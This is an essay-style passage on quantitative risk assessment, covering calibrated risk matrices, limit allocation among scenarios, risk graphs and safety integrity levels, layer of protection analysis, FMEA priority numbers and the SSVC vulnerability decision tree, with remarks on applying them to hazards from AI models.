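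The 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE doubts whether it is valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model differs even more from a chemical plant, so setting a limit for AI requires a separate political judgement.

### Drawing the limit on the matrix

Once someone has chosen a limit, the designer gives each band on both axes a numerical range, preferably spanning a factor of ten, and draws the limit as a line across the grid. Cells wholly above the line are red, cells wholly below it are green, and cells that the line crosses are yellow.

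The matrix below applies this procedure to HSE's upper line, on which frequency times deaths equals 0.01 a year.

| Frequency | 1–10 deaths | 10–100 deaths | 100–1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Red | Red | Red |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | Green | Green | Yellow |
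| Once in 100,000 to 1 million years | Green | Green | Green |

In the top left cell, the lowest possible risk is 0.01 events a year with one death each, or 0.01 deaths a year. That is exactly the limit, so the rest of the cell lies above it. In the yellow cell below, the risk runs from 0.001 to 0.1 deaths a year, so a hazard there may be anywhere from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit. For triage, yellow is a reason to study the hazard further. No red cell shares an edge with a green one, as Cox's rules require, although red and green cells meet at corners.

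The line fits the grid neatly only because it passes through the corners of the cells. If the limit were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the line would cross two diagonals of cells. A line with a slope of −1.5 would not follow the diagonals at all. Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a ‘one size fits all’ approach to risk matrices?*, attribute this difficulty to the many corners in a matrix, and describe an F-N curve as a matrix with so many cells that the corners have disappeared. A designer who wants all three of HSE's regions must also draw the lower line, which widens the yellow zone to three diagonals.

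The cells can show how much protection a hazard needs instead of colours. An example in Baybutt's 2015 presentation gives the required risk reduction in powers of ten. A scenario that could kill up to 1,000 people once in 100 years gets a 6, which means safeguards must make it a million times rarer.

With either kind of output, the ranges, the limit and the arithmetic determine the colours, rather than the designer's intuition. Anyone who thinks a cell has the wrong colour has to dispute one of those three.

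### Dividing the limit among scenarios

The matrix above has a serious flaw. HSE's limit applies to all the accidents that could happen at a site, but an assessor rates one scenario at a time. According to Primatech's *Calibration of Risk Matrices*, a company that applies the limit for a whole facility to single scenarios will tolerate far more risk than it intended. The company must first divide the limit among the scenarios, a step called allocation. With equal shares:

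scenario limit = total limit / number of scenarios

Baybutt's presentation uses a facility where the limit on any one person's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year. The table shows the limit for each scenario, and the total risk a person could face if the company did not divide the overall limit among the scenarios.

| Number of scenarios | Limit for each scenario | Possible total risk without division |
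|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of scenarios moves the boundary down by one row of the matrix. If a site has ten scenarios, a scenario that would kill 10 to 100 people once in 1,000 to 10,000 years is red instead of yellow.

The designer also has to count the right scenarios. Primatech's *Allocation of Risk Tolerance Criteria* gives the example of a facility where 1,000 scenarios could kill somebody but no more than 100 could kill the same person. For individual risk, the company should divide its total limit by 100 to get the limit for each scenario. Dividing by 1,000 would make each scenario's limit ten times too strict. The 100 must include accidents that kill the person together with others, even if they start in another part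 of the facility. The company should also reserve part of the total limit for other dangers, such as falls.

Societal risk is harder to divide because the number of scenarios varies with severity. On HSE's line, the limit on the total frequency of accidents is 0.009 a year for those that kill one to nine people and 0.0009 a year for those that kill 10 to 99. If a site has 30 scenarios in the milder group and five in the more severe group, the limits for each scenario are 0.0003 and 0.00018 a year. The limit for each scenario is therefore less than twice as strict in the more severe group, although the limit on the total is ten times as strict.

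Few companies count this carefully. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that industry generally divides the limit for a whole site by ten, assuming that the site has about ten similar possible major accidents. For an existing site, they start from HSE's upper limit of one single-death accident in 100 years, move to one in 1,000 years, which is the middle of the tolerable region, and divide by ten to get one in 10,000 years. For an accident that kills ten people, the target is one in 100,000 years. They admit that ten is probably the wrong number for many sites. They also recommend more detailed quantitative methods for any accident that could kill more than ten people, which would include the AI hazards that cause the most concern.

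Equal shares can make a scenario unacceptable at a site that is well within its total limit. Suppose nine scenarios each have a frequency of 1 in a million a year and a tenth has 50 in a million. The total of 59 in a million is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the tenth scenario is at five times its share of 10 in a million. This matters little for triage, since the tenth scenario causes most of the risk and deserves attention first. Unequal shares are more flexible but easier to abuse. Lewis warns that if a company divides its limit among facilities by size, managers may misuse the method to keep a facility within its limit.

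### How splitting defeats the limit

The UK Ministry of Defence's warning about accident splitting also applies to a calibrated matrix. If a facility divides a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year equally among 100 scenarios, each has a limit of 1 in a million a year. A scenario with a frequency of 5 in a million a year fails. But if an analyst splits it into ten variants with a frequency of 0.5 in a million each, all ten pass, although nothing at the facility has changed.

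Recounting the scenarios does not solve the problem. There are now 109, so the limit for each falls to 0.92 in a million, but the ten variants still meet it, and six would have been enough.

With the new count, the total can't exceed 1 in 10,000 a year if every scenario meets its limit and the analyst has divided by the true number of scenarios. But the facility's largest problem no longer appears on the list of priorities, which defeats the purpose of triage. Without a new count, analysts could split each of the 100 scenarios into ten and keep the limit of 1 in a million for each of the resulting 1,000. The total could then reach 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit, with every cell green.

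Baybutt describes the same trick on a larger scale. A company whose facility has twice the tolerable risk could, in theory, declare it two facilities and meet the limit for each without making anyone safer.

### The number of scenarios is a judgement

Even an honest analyst has to decide how many scenarios there are. Primatech notes that the number depends on how finely the analyst describes them, how complex the process is and the range of hazards. For a general-purpose AI model, one analyst might list 30 kinds of misuse and another 3,000. These analysts would place the boundary two rows apart even if they agreed about how often AI-enabled attacks happen.

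Baybutt also points out that analysts cannot be sure how many scenarios to divide the total limit among unless they have identified all of them. If they have, they can add up the scenarios' risks and compare the sum with the limit, so allocation is most useful when the number of scenarios is uncertain.

Because the number differs from site to site, Primatech concludes that each facility and process needs its own matrix. That makes it hard to compare ratings across a company. Stanley and colleagues have seen similar sites with similar hazards use targets that sometimes differed by orders of magnitude, with little justification. A calibrated matrix can hide such a difference because its users see only the colours.

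### Comparing different kinds of harm

A limit expressed in deaths does not cover stolen data, a polluted river or a week without electricity. To put such harms on the same matrix as deaths, the designer needs a common measure. The UK Ministry of Defence counts "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", and Stanley and colleagues count an injury as a tenth of a death. Baybutt also weighs harms against each other in an example matrix for individual risk, which has separate columns for first aid, lost working time, hospital treatment and death. It allows each harm to occur ten times as often as the next worse one. Stanley and colleagues reject matrices for individual risk because limits on individual risk apply only to death.

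Money is the broadest common measure. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in its cost-benefit analyses. At that rate, a cyberattack that causes £500 million of damage is equivalent to 500 deaths. If preventing a death were valued at £10 million, the same attack would be equivalent to 50 deaths and fall into a milder band. HSE considers higher values appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse. It also says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations.

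Nicholls and Carroll advise using a separate matrix for each kind of harm. This avoids doubtful conversions between kinds of harm, but each matrix needs its own limit, and a manager still has to decide whether a red rating for pollution is more urgent than a red rating for deaths.

### Proposed remedies

Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, suggest combining scenarios before comparing them with the limit. For each number of deaths, the analyst plots the total frequency of all scenarios that would kill at least that many people. Suppose criminals could use an AI model to attack any of ten hospitals, and an attack on each one would kill 20 people and happen once in 10,000 years. If HSE's line applied, it would allow accidents with at least 20 deaths once in 2,000 years. Each attack would pass on its own, but together they would happen once in 1,000 years, twice as often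 as the limit allows. The total is the same whether the analyst lists the attacks as one scenario or ten, so splitting a scenario into smaller ones can't bring it within the limit.

The disadvantage is that the analyst must estimate a frequency for every scenario before judging any of them. The total also omits any scenario that nobody has thought of. The analyst can reserve part of the limit for such omissions, much as Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" category to their list of scenarios, but the size of the reserve is another guess. If the analyst reserved half of a 1 in 10,000 limit, each of 100 known scenarios would have a limit of 1 in 2 million.

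Nicholls and Smith would first sort scenarios by severity alone, without using numerical limits on risk. They have watched teams waste a lot of time arguing about the frequency of events that nobody present had experienced, and they warn that layers of assumptions can create a false sense of accuracy. Scenarios that could kill several people would go on to a full calculation, and those that could kill one person would go on to a semi-quantitative assessment. Milder ones would need no further calculation. They also suggest exploring a rule that sets the number of independent safeguards by severity, such as one for a mild accident and two for a moderate one.

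Nicholls and Carroll mention the objection that severity alone gives little basis for ranking. This is a particular problem for AI, because many misuses of a powerful model could kill several people in the worst case, so all of them would go on to a full calculation. Still, if assessors can't say whether an attack would happen once in ten years or once in 10,000, a frequency band adds little information.

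## Risk graphs: a few questions calibrated to a tolerable frequency

A risk graph splits the likelihood of harm into questions such as how often a hazard would arise, whether anyone would be nearby and whether those people could get away. Assessors may be able to answer these questions even when they can't say how often the hazard will kill people.

The method comes from a German standard, DIN V 19250, and engineers first used it for machinery, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*. Oil and chemical companies adopted it through two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants.

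### Four questions and a safety integrity level

In a process plant, assessors use a risk graph to determine how reliable a safety function must be. A typical safety function consists of a sensor that detects high pressure, a controller, and a valve that shuts off the supply. The assessors assume this function is missing and answer four questions. The ranges below come from an example in IEC 61511.

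| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Consequence (C): how many people would die if the area were occupied? | CA: minor injury only; CB: 0.01 to 0.1; CC: 0.1 to 1; CD: more than 1 |
| Exposure (F): how much of the time is the area occupied? | FA: less than 10%; FB: 10% or more |
| Avoidance (P): could people avoid the harm? | PA: yes, under strict conditions; PB: no |
| Demand rate (W): how often would the event happen without the safety function? | W1: less than 0.1 times a year; W2: 0.1 to 1; W3: 1 to 10 |

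The consequence can be a fraction because assessors multiply the number of people in the area by the chance that the accident would kill each of them. Torres-Echeverria's *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* lists the standard's example values for this chance, which run from 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material to 1 for an explosion. If two people are near a large release, which has a value of 0.1, the consequence is 0.2 deaths, which is CC. Assessors may choose PA only if operators would learn that the safety function had failed, would have a separate way to shut down the plant or escape, and would have enough time to do so, normally more than an hour.

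The first three answers lead to one of six rows, and the demand rate selects the column.

| Row | W3 | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor injury) | a | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | a | – |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | a |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 (CD, FB and PB) | b | 4 | 3 |

A dash means that the hazard needs no safety function, "a" that it needs nothing special, and "b" that a single function is not enough. The numbers are safety integrity levels, which set how often a function may fail when the plant needs it.

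| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

This table applies to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) compares them to a car's airbags. For functions in frequent or constant use, such as steering, the standards define the levels by failures per hour. The same equipment can therefore have two levels. A function that fails once in 50 years on average reaches only level 1 against a hazard that arises every two weeks. It reaches level 3 against another hazard that arises once in ten years, because its use every two weeks would quickly reveal any failure.

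The published graph is only an example and is not tied to any particular limit on risk. Torres-Echeverria warns companies not to use it until they have calibrated it for their own plant.

### One calibration from start to finish

*Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking under IEC 61508/61511* (Wass, 2004) describes how a British engineering consultancy calibrated a risk graph. Wass starts from HSE's upper limit of once in 5,000 years for an accident that kills 50 people. He then sets the target at once in 50,000 years, which is ten times stricter and falls in the middle of the tolerable region on a logarithmic scale.

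On HSE's line, an accident that kills one person may happen 50 times as often as one that kills 50. That gives a limit of one death in 1,000 years for the whole site. Wass then assumes the site has 100 scenarios that could kill one person, and allows each to do so once in 100,000 years.

At one point the paper gives the site's limit as one death in 100 years. The 100 must be a misprint for 1,000, because dividing that limit among 100 scenarios would give each a limit of once in 10,000 years, not the once in 100,000 years that Wass uses.

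The protection that each path through the graph requires follows from a division:

required probability of failure = target frequency / (event frequency × chance that someone is present × chance that they fail to avoid harm)

Wass sets each of the last two factors to 1 or 0.1. He calls the final one the probability of "avoiding harm", but the formula only makes sense if it is the probability of failing to avoid harm.

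Suppose a vessel would burst once in 3 to 33 years without a safety function. The middle of this band is about once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year. Someone is within lethal range a tenth of the time and would have no chance to escape. The vessel would then kill someone 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 times a year. The target is 0.00001 times a year, so the safety function may fail at most 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001 of the times it is needed, which is the strictest end of level 2.

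Engineers like to estimate in powers of ten, so the band runs from 3 to 33 years to keep "once in ten years" well inside it instead of on a boundary.

Wass's graph first gives the required probability of failure. The team then accounts for the risk reduction from other safeguards before converting the result into a safety integrity level. If the vessel had an independent relief valve that failed one time in 100, the electronic function would only have to reduce the risk by a factor of 10.

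The result also depends on which value represents the band. Wass uses the middle, while Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the highest frequency. For the vessel, that is once in three years, which lowers the allowed probability of failure to 0.0003 and raises the requirement to level 3. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes an even more cautious approach, in which a hazard meets the limit even if all its parameters are at the worst end of their ranges. IEC calls this very conservative because very few hazards are at the worst end of every range.

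### Ten scenarios instead of a hundred

Wass believes that many industrial sites typically have 100 scenarios, whereas industry usually assumes about ten, according to Stanley and colleagues. With ten scenarios, each is allowed to cause a death once in 10,000 years, and the function on the vessel is allowed to fail 1% of the time, which is level 1 instead of level 2.

The number of scenarios affects how much a company can justify spending on further safety measures, because a stricter initial target leaves less risk to remove. Under British law, a company is expected to consider such measures even after it has met its target. Wass imagines a function that brings a hazard exactly to the target of one death in 100,000 years and stays in service for 20 years. The remaining risk is 0.0002 deaths. At £10 million per death prevented, the figure he uses for high-hazard processes, it would be reasonable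 to spend about £2,000 to eliminate most of that risk. With ten scenarios the target is looser, so the remaining risk is ten times as large and the justifiable spending rises to £20,000.

For accidents that could kill ten people, Wass lowers the tolerable frequency by a factor of ten, but also assumes that the site has fewer such scenarios. He doesn't say how many fewer, although the number of scenarios affects the target as directly as it does for single deaths.

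### How wide ranges add up

Each answer in a risk graph stands for a range, and the ranges multiply. Suppose assessors estimate that an event would happen between 0.1 and 1 times a year, that people are present between 10% and 100% of the time, and that they would fail to escape in between 10% and 100% of cases. Someone could then come to harm as rarely as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year or as often as once a year. Two hazards that follow the same path may differ by a factor of 1,000, which is three safety integrity levels. Foord and colleagues also count the ranges for consequence and for the safety integrity level itself, and get a factor of 100,000.

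Few hazards are at the extremes on every question. If the true values are independent and evenly spread over the three bands on a logarithmic scale, nine out of ten hazards on this path will lie within a factor of about 46 of one another, which is still much wider than a single level.

But the answers may not be independent. *Where are your SIL assessments now?*, which draws on Fearnley's years of leading such assessments, describes a common error. A team assumes that an alarm makes the accident less likely and that an operator is nearby only a tenth of the time. But when the alarm sounds, the control room often sends an operator to check whether it is real, so the chance that someone is present rises to 1. The team has then underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

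Having only two values for exposure can also cause errors in the other direction. If a long pipeline breaks, the chance that anyone is close to the break may be 0.01, but the lowest value the graph offers is 0.1. Fearnley has also seen companies claim very low exposure because they planned to restrict access to an area, but the restriction turned out to be a line painted on the ground, and staff were storing spare equipment behind it.

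Foord and colleagues conclude that a company must calibrate its graph conservatively. In their view, a risk graph satisfies the legal duty to make a "suitable" and "sufficient" assessment only if there are many hazards, each a small part of the total risk, so that overestimates and underestimates are likely to average out. They average out only partly, because each error multiplies the estimate instead of adding to it. Suppose a team estimates that two hazards each cause one death in 1,000 years. If one estimate is ten times too high and the other ten times too low, the true total is 10.1 deaths in 1,000 years, not the estimated two. Conservative calibration can compensate for this, but it can be expensive, since raising one function by a single level can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Torres-Echeverria.

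The condition that each hazard is a small part of the total may not hold for a powerful AI model, since one or two catastrophic misuses could account for most of its risk. An error in assessing one of those misuses would not average out.

### Quick screening, then closer analysis

These errors are easier to accept if the graph is used only for a first sorting. A plant may have hundreds of safety functions, and most of them turn out to matter little. Foord and colleagues give the results for a fairly typical offshore gas platform.

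| Required level | Number of functions |
|---|---|
| None | 281 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 |

A team can assess about 25 functions a day with a risk graph, but only about five with layer of protection analysis, a more detailed method. Assessing all 300 functions would therefore take 12 days with the graph and 60 with the detailed method. For large new installations, Foord and colleagues recommend starting with the graph and then reassessing the functions at level 2 or above. Wass's procedure follows the same rule and allows either layer of protection analysis or a fault tree for the second step. On this platform, only one function would need that step. Torres-Echeverria describes a more cautious version that reassesses every function assigned a level, which here would mean 19 functions and about four more days.

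Wass has seen how a team can wrongly screen out a hazard at the first step. Design teams often list many features that seem to prevent an accident, but some of these turn out to depend on one another, so the team's frequency estimate is too optimistic. He also found that without an experienced risk assessor, teams could not make realistic estimates for events rarer than the 3-to-33-year band. This is a serious limitation because the events that matter most are often much rarer.

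The question about demand rate causes part of the difficulty. The demand rate is how often every other safeguard has failed and the safety function is the last resort, not how often something first goes wrong. People have little experience of such situations. Assessors must also ignore safeguards that they take for granted, and Wass notes that teams tend to discuss the details of a shutdown system already on the drawings instead of the hazard it is meant to control.

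Foord and colleagues say risk graphs are unsuitable for functions that act after an accident has begun, such as fire detection and emergency shutdown. Plants need these functions perhaps once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, which is rarer than most graphs cover. The outcomes also range from one injured person to a major loss of life, depending on chance events, so no single answer to the consequence question can represent them. Analysts often use event trees for such functions, and could do the same for cyberattacks, whose outcomes also vary widely.

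### Layer of protection analysis

In layer of protection analysis, assessors estimate the frequency of harm by multiplying the frequency of the first failure by the probability that each safeguard fails and by the probability of other necessary conditions, such as someone being present. They then divide the result by the tolerable frequency to find the factor by which a new safety function must reduce the risk.

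Foord and colleagues apply the method to a pipeline where a fire could kill up to 50 people if nobody isolated the damaged section.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Escalating fire, if the pipeline is not isolated | Once in 430 years |
| Control of ignition sources fails | 0.1 |
| The jet of fire points in a dangerous direction | 1/6 |
| Resulting frequency | Once in about 26,000 years |
| Target | Once in 10 million years |
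| Required reduction | 385 times (level 2) |

The team found that a single valve could not reach level 2, but adding a separate manual valve as a backup would make that level achievable. Operators might also isolate the pipeline by hand after an alarm, but the team gave no credit for this.

Because every factor is visible, readers can spot possible errors that they could not find from a cell in a risk graph alone. The paper's table describes the starting event as an *ignited* leak, yet the calculation also includes a factor of 0.1 for controlling ignition sources. If the frequency of once in 430 years already excludes leaks that do not ignite, the analysis counts the same protection twice. The required reduction would then be a factor of 3,850, which is level 3.

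The method depends on safeguards being independent. Fearnley has seen old assessments that counted an alarm, the operator's response and an automatic action as three layers, though all three relied on the same instrument. In another case, a team wanted credit for operators pressing the emergency stop on a compressor. Fearnley asked them to ring the control room, where the staff said they would send someone to look and then wait for the automatic shutdown, because restarting the plant took 24 hours. Neither layer of protection analysis nor a risk graph accounts for a single cause that disables several safeguards at once, so analysing such a cause requires a fault tree.

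Fearnley reports that checks for clients found essentially the same safety integrity levels with a risk graph as with a more detailed analysis, provided that the company had calibrated its graph consistently with that analysis. This is encouraging for users of a quick tool, but it is a consultant's summary without published data. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that their levels are right.

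Even when both methods give the same level, the detailed method is more precise. It might give a required risk reduction of 150 times, while the graph gives only "level 2", which covers anything from 100 to 1,000. To be safe, Fearnley advises engineers who use a graph to aim for the top of the range. The vessel in Wass's calibration, for example, needs a reduction of 1,000 times, so a function that only just qualified for level 2 would leave the risk ten times too high.

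In *The use of risk matrices and risk graphs for SIL determination*, Baybutt (2013) argues that layer of protection analysis and other more quantitative methods are better than risk graphs at dividing a limit among hazards and accounting for the risk of a whole facility. Torres-Echeverria adds that even a well-designed graph cannot explicitly show that the remaining risk meets a company's limit. He also notes that improving a graph enough to match a more detailed method may take as much work as using that method.

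Whichever method a company uses, its assessment can go out of date. Fearnley knows very few companies that routinely check whether the safeguards in their old assessments still exist. Often someone has marked a task as closed when they have only asked a colleague to do it. A chemical plant may change little in five years, but an AI model's next release could make its assessment obsolete.

### Recovering the limit in an existing tool

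Many organisations use a risk graph or scoring chart without knowing what limit on risk it implies. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on machinery and process plants, sets out a numerical logic that engineers can use to check such tools. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, adopted the report unchanged in January 2024.

The idea is to run the calibration backwards. Wass chose a target and divided it by the other factors to find the allowed probability of failure. With an existing tool, the engineer knows the allowed probability and multiplies instead:

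implied limit = allowed probability of failure × event frequency × chance of presence × chance of failing to avoid harm

In row 6 of the IEC 61511 example graph, the accident would kill more than one person, and people may always be present and can't escape, so the last two factors are 1. In column W2, the event happens up to once a year and the graph requires level 4, which allows a failure probability of up to 0.0001. The implied limit is 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. In column W1, the event happens up to 0.1 times a year and level 3 allows a failure probability of up to 0.001, so the limit is the same.

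A company that copied this graph would therefore accept an accident with several deaths up to once in 10,000 years for each scenario, ten times as often as Wass accepts a single death. With 100 such scenarios, the total could reach once in 100 years. HSE's upper line allows accidents with two or more deaths only once in 200 years. The company could correct this by lowering all the demand-rate bands tenfold. If W2 covered 0.01 to 0.1 events a year instead of 0.1 to 1, the implied limit for each scenario would fall to once in 100,000 years.

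For tools with scores, IEC puts the parameters on a logarithmic scale and plots the highest failure rate the tool allows against the total score, separately for each severity level. If one point represents a factor of ten, each extra point should lower the allowed failure rate by a factor of ten. Where it doesn't, the tool allows different amounts of risk for equally severe hazards. IEC analyses a risk matrix and a risk graph from two machinery standards this way.

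Multiplying along the paths of a graph can also reveal rank reversals. Lundteigen and Rausand report that a hazard in the fifth row of the standard graph may be less severe than one in the third, even though the graph requires more protection for it. IEC accepts that designers may have good reasons to depart from purely numerical logic, but the calculation shows where they do so.

The calculation works only if the tool's output has a numerical meaning. Safety integrity levels have one because each level limits how often a function may fail. If an AI developer's chart requires "strong safeguards" for "high" hazards and nobody has stated how often those safeguards may fail, the calculation cannot recover a limit because there is no number to multiply.

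## Priority scores: multiplying ratings, and the alternatives

A priority score is usually the product of several ratings, but those ratings often show only rank order. The best-known example is the risk priority number, which engineers calculate in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, with the effects, causes and existing checks for each. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection in advance (D), where 10 means very severe, very likely or impossible to detect.

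risk priority number = S × O × D

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works first on the failure with the highest number. Unlike a matrix, the method includes a third factor and ranks failures instead of sorting them into a few colours. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* describes it as well documented and easy to apply, but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

### Ties between very different hazards

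Three ratings from 1 to 10 can form 1,000 combinations, but Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that these give only 120 different products. For example, no product falls between 900 and 1,000, and 24 combinations have a product of 120, including 2 × 6 × 10 and 4 × 5 × 6.

Wheeler takes two problems from the 15 combinations that give 360, using the car industry's definitions of the ratings.

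| Problem | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety failure without warning | 10 | 9 | 4 | 360 |
| Poor fit and finish | 4 | 9 | 10 | 360 |

Each failure would affect about one vehicle in three. Engineers have a moderately high chance of finding the safety failure at the design stage and no chance of finding the cosmetic one. A manager who saw only the score would treat the two failures as equally urgent. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 862 score lower than 360, but the manager might treat neither failure as urgent because 360 looks low on a scale that reaches 1,000.

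A shorter scale does not help. One of Wheeler's clients switched to four levels, numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations of ratings gave only 16 different products.

### Distances that nobody defined

The ties follow from multiplying ordinal ratings. Wheeler explains that addition makes sense only if the steps between levels are equal, and that multiplication also needs a true zero. FMEA ratings have neither equal steps nor a true zero. Celsius temperatures have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is 10 degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot.

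An older version of the car industry's occurrence scale shows how uneven the steps can be. Level 2 meant one failure in 150,000 vehicles and level 3 meant one in 15,000, while level 9 meant one in three and level 10 meant one in two. Moving from 2 to 3 makes the failure ten times as frequent but raises the product by only 50%.

This can produce rank reversals far larger than those in a well-designed matrix. Suppose that every level on all three scales stood for a factor of ten. A hazard rated 10, 10 and 1 would score 100, and one rated 5, 5 and 5 would score 125, so the team would start with the second. But the first hazard's risk would be a million (10⁶) times as large, because its ratings add up to 21 and the second's add up to 15.

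Many companies also set a threshold above which engineers must act. With a threshold of 100, a hazard rated 10 for severity, the maximum, and 3 for both occurrence and detection scores 90 and needs no action. Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a software vendor's guide, advises users to write down the reason for their threshold and to revisit it when the resulting list becomes unworkable. This ties the threshold to how much work a team can do, which is sensible for managing a department but doesn't measure how much risk remains.

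Several readers of Wheeler's column defended the method. One argued that the number is only an aid to engineering judgement, and that any failure that endangers life needs attention whatever its score. Another sorts failures into three classes by severity and uses the product of the ratings only within each class. These habits prevent the worst mistakes, but only by overriding the product. Wheeler himself thinks that doing an FMEA before production is better than doing nothing, because the team may notice something it had overlooked. He objects mainly to the multiplication, but he also considers ratings of likelihood very subjective, which is why he never uses FMEAs himself.

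### Adding levels instead of multiplying them

The solution is to assign a quantity to every level and make each quantity the same multiple of the one below it, preferably ten times. Adding the levels is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities, as with the logarithmic bands of a matrix. The scale below is an invented example.

| Level | Severity | Occurrence | Chance that nobody detects it in time |
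|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 death | Once in 10,000 years | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 deaths | Once in 1,000 years | 0.01 |
| 3 | 100 deaths | Once in 100 years | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1,000 deaths | Once in 10 years | 1 |
| 5 | – | Once a year | – |

"Occurrence" here means how often somebody attempts an attack or a fault arises, and the last column is the chance that it goes on to cause harm. The expected number of deaths a year is:

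10^(S − 1) × 10^(O − 5) × 10^(D − 4) = 10^(S + O + D − 10)

A sum of 10 therefore means one expected death a year, and each point lower divides that number by ten. If the limit is 0.01 expected deaths a year, as on the HSE line used earlier for the matrix, a hazard may score at most 8. If an organisation divides that limit equally among ten scenarios, each may score at most 7.

Consider two hazards on this scale:

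| Hazard | S | O | D | Expected deaths a year | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large attack that monitoring nearly always stops | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 16 | 9 |
| Small attack that monitoring usually stops | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 18 | 8 |

The product ranks the small attack higher, although the large one causes ten times as many expected deaths. The sum ranks them correctly and shows that the large attack exceeds the limit.

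Adding the ratings would help little unless the levels were also defined. The two car problems above both have a sum of 23, so they would still tie. That tie is correct only if their six-level difference in severity offsets their six-level difference in detection, which can be checked only if the scale states what quantity each level stands for.

Rounding also makes the sum imprecise. If assessors round each of the three quantities to the nearest power of ten, each may be wrong by a factor of about 3, so the true risk may be about 30 times higher or lower than the score implies. A cautious organisation would therefore investigate any hazard within two points of the limit. The repair also requires experts to estimate the chance that nobody detects an attack in time. For a new AI capability, they may have no better basis for this estimate than for the others.

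### Putting severity first

Wheeler's alternative keeps the ratings separate. The team rates each factor from 1 to 5 and writes the three digits side by side in the order severity, occurrence, detection. It then sorts the 125 possible codes from highest to lowest. Every combination has its own code, and the method uses only the order of the levels.

The drawback is that higher occurrence and detection ratings can never make up for a severity rating one level lower. A hazard coded 511 always comes before one coded 455, even if the second is almost certain and nobody could detect it. If each level stood for a factor of ten, the second hazard's risk would be ten million times as large. One of Wheeler's readers raised a milder version of this problem by asking whether 799 or 811 is really the higher risk.

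In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with Action Priority. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the ratings, they look up the combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. According to Sensemore, the purpose was to prevent the multiplication from cancelling out a high severity. Three invented hazards illustrate the table's effect.

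| Hazard | S | O | D | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail occasionally, and tests usually reveal it | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |
| Trim rattles in most cars, and tests never reveal it | 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 | Medium |
| Brakes fail extremely rarely, and tests never reveal it | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The table reverses the order of the brake failure and the rattle. But as in Cox's matrices, a hazard with the lowest likelihood rating gets the lowest priority no matter how severe it is. This may be reasonable for a car part that has worked for decades, but for a new AI capability the lowest rating may only mean that nobody has seen the harm yet.

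Action Priority rates how urgently engineers should improve a design, not how much risk the design poses. It has only three levels for 1,000 combinations of ratings, so large groups of hazards tie. The committee that filled in the table relied on its own judgement rather than a stated limit on risk. The table's advantage over multiplying the ratings is that anyone who disagrees with a cell can find and dispute it.

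### A decision tree for software flaws

Security teams face a sorting problem closer to that of AI developers, because they learn of far more software flaws than they can repair at once. In 2019, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a decision tree for sorting these flaws, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). "Stakeholder-specific" means a software maker and a hospital that uses the software may follow different trees for the same flaw.

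The version used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA has four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? (No; a working demonstration is public; yes)
- Could attackers automate the attack? (No; yes)
- How much control would they gain? (Partial; total)
- How badly would the organisation's work and public well-being suffer? (Low; medium; high)

The answers form 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths, each leading to one of four decisions. The least urgent, "Track", means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and the most urgent, "Act", means repairing it as soon as possible. The decision is "Act" if, for example, attackers already exploit the flaw automatically to take total control of an essential system.

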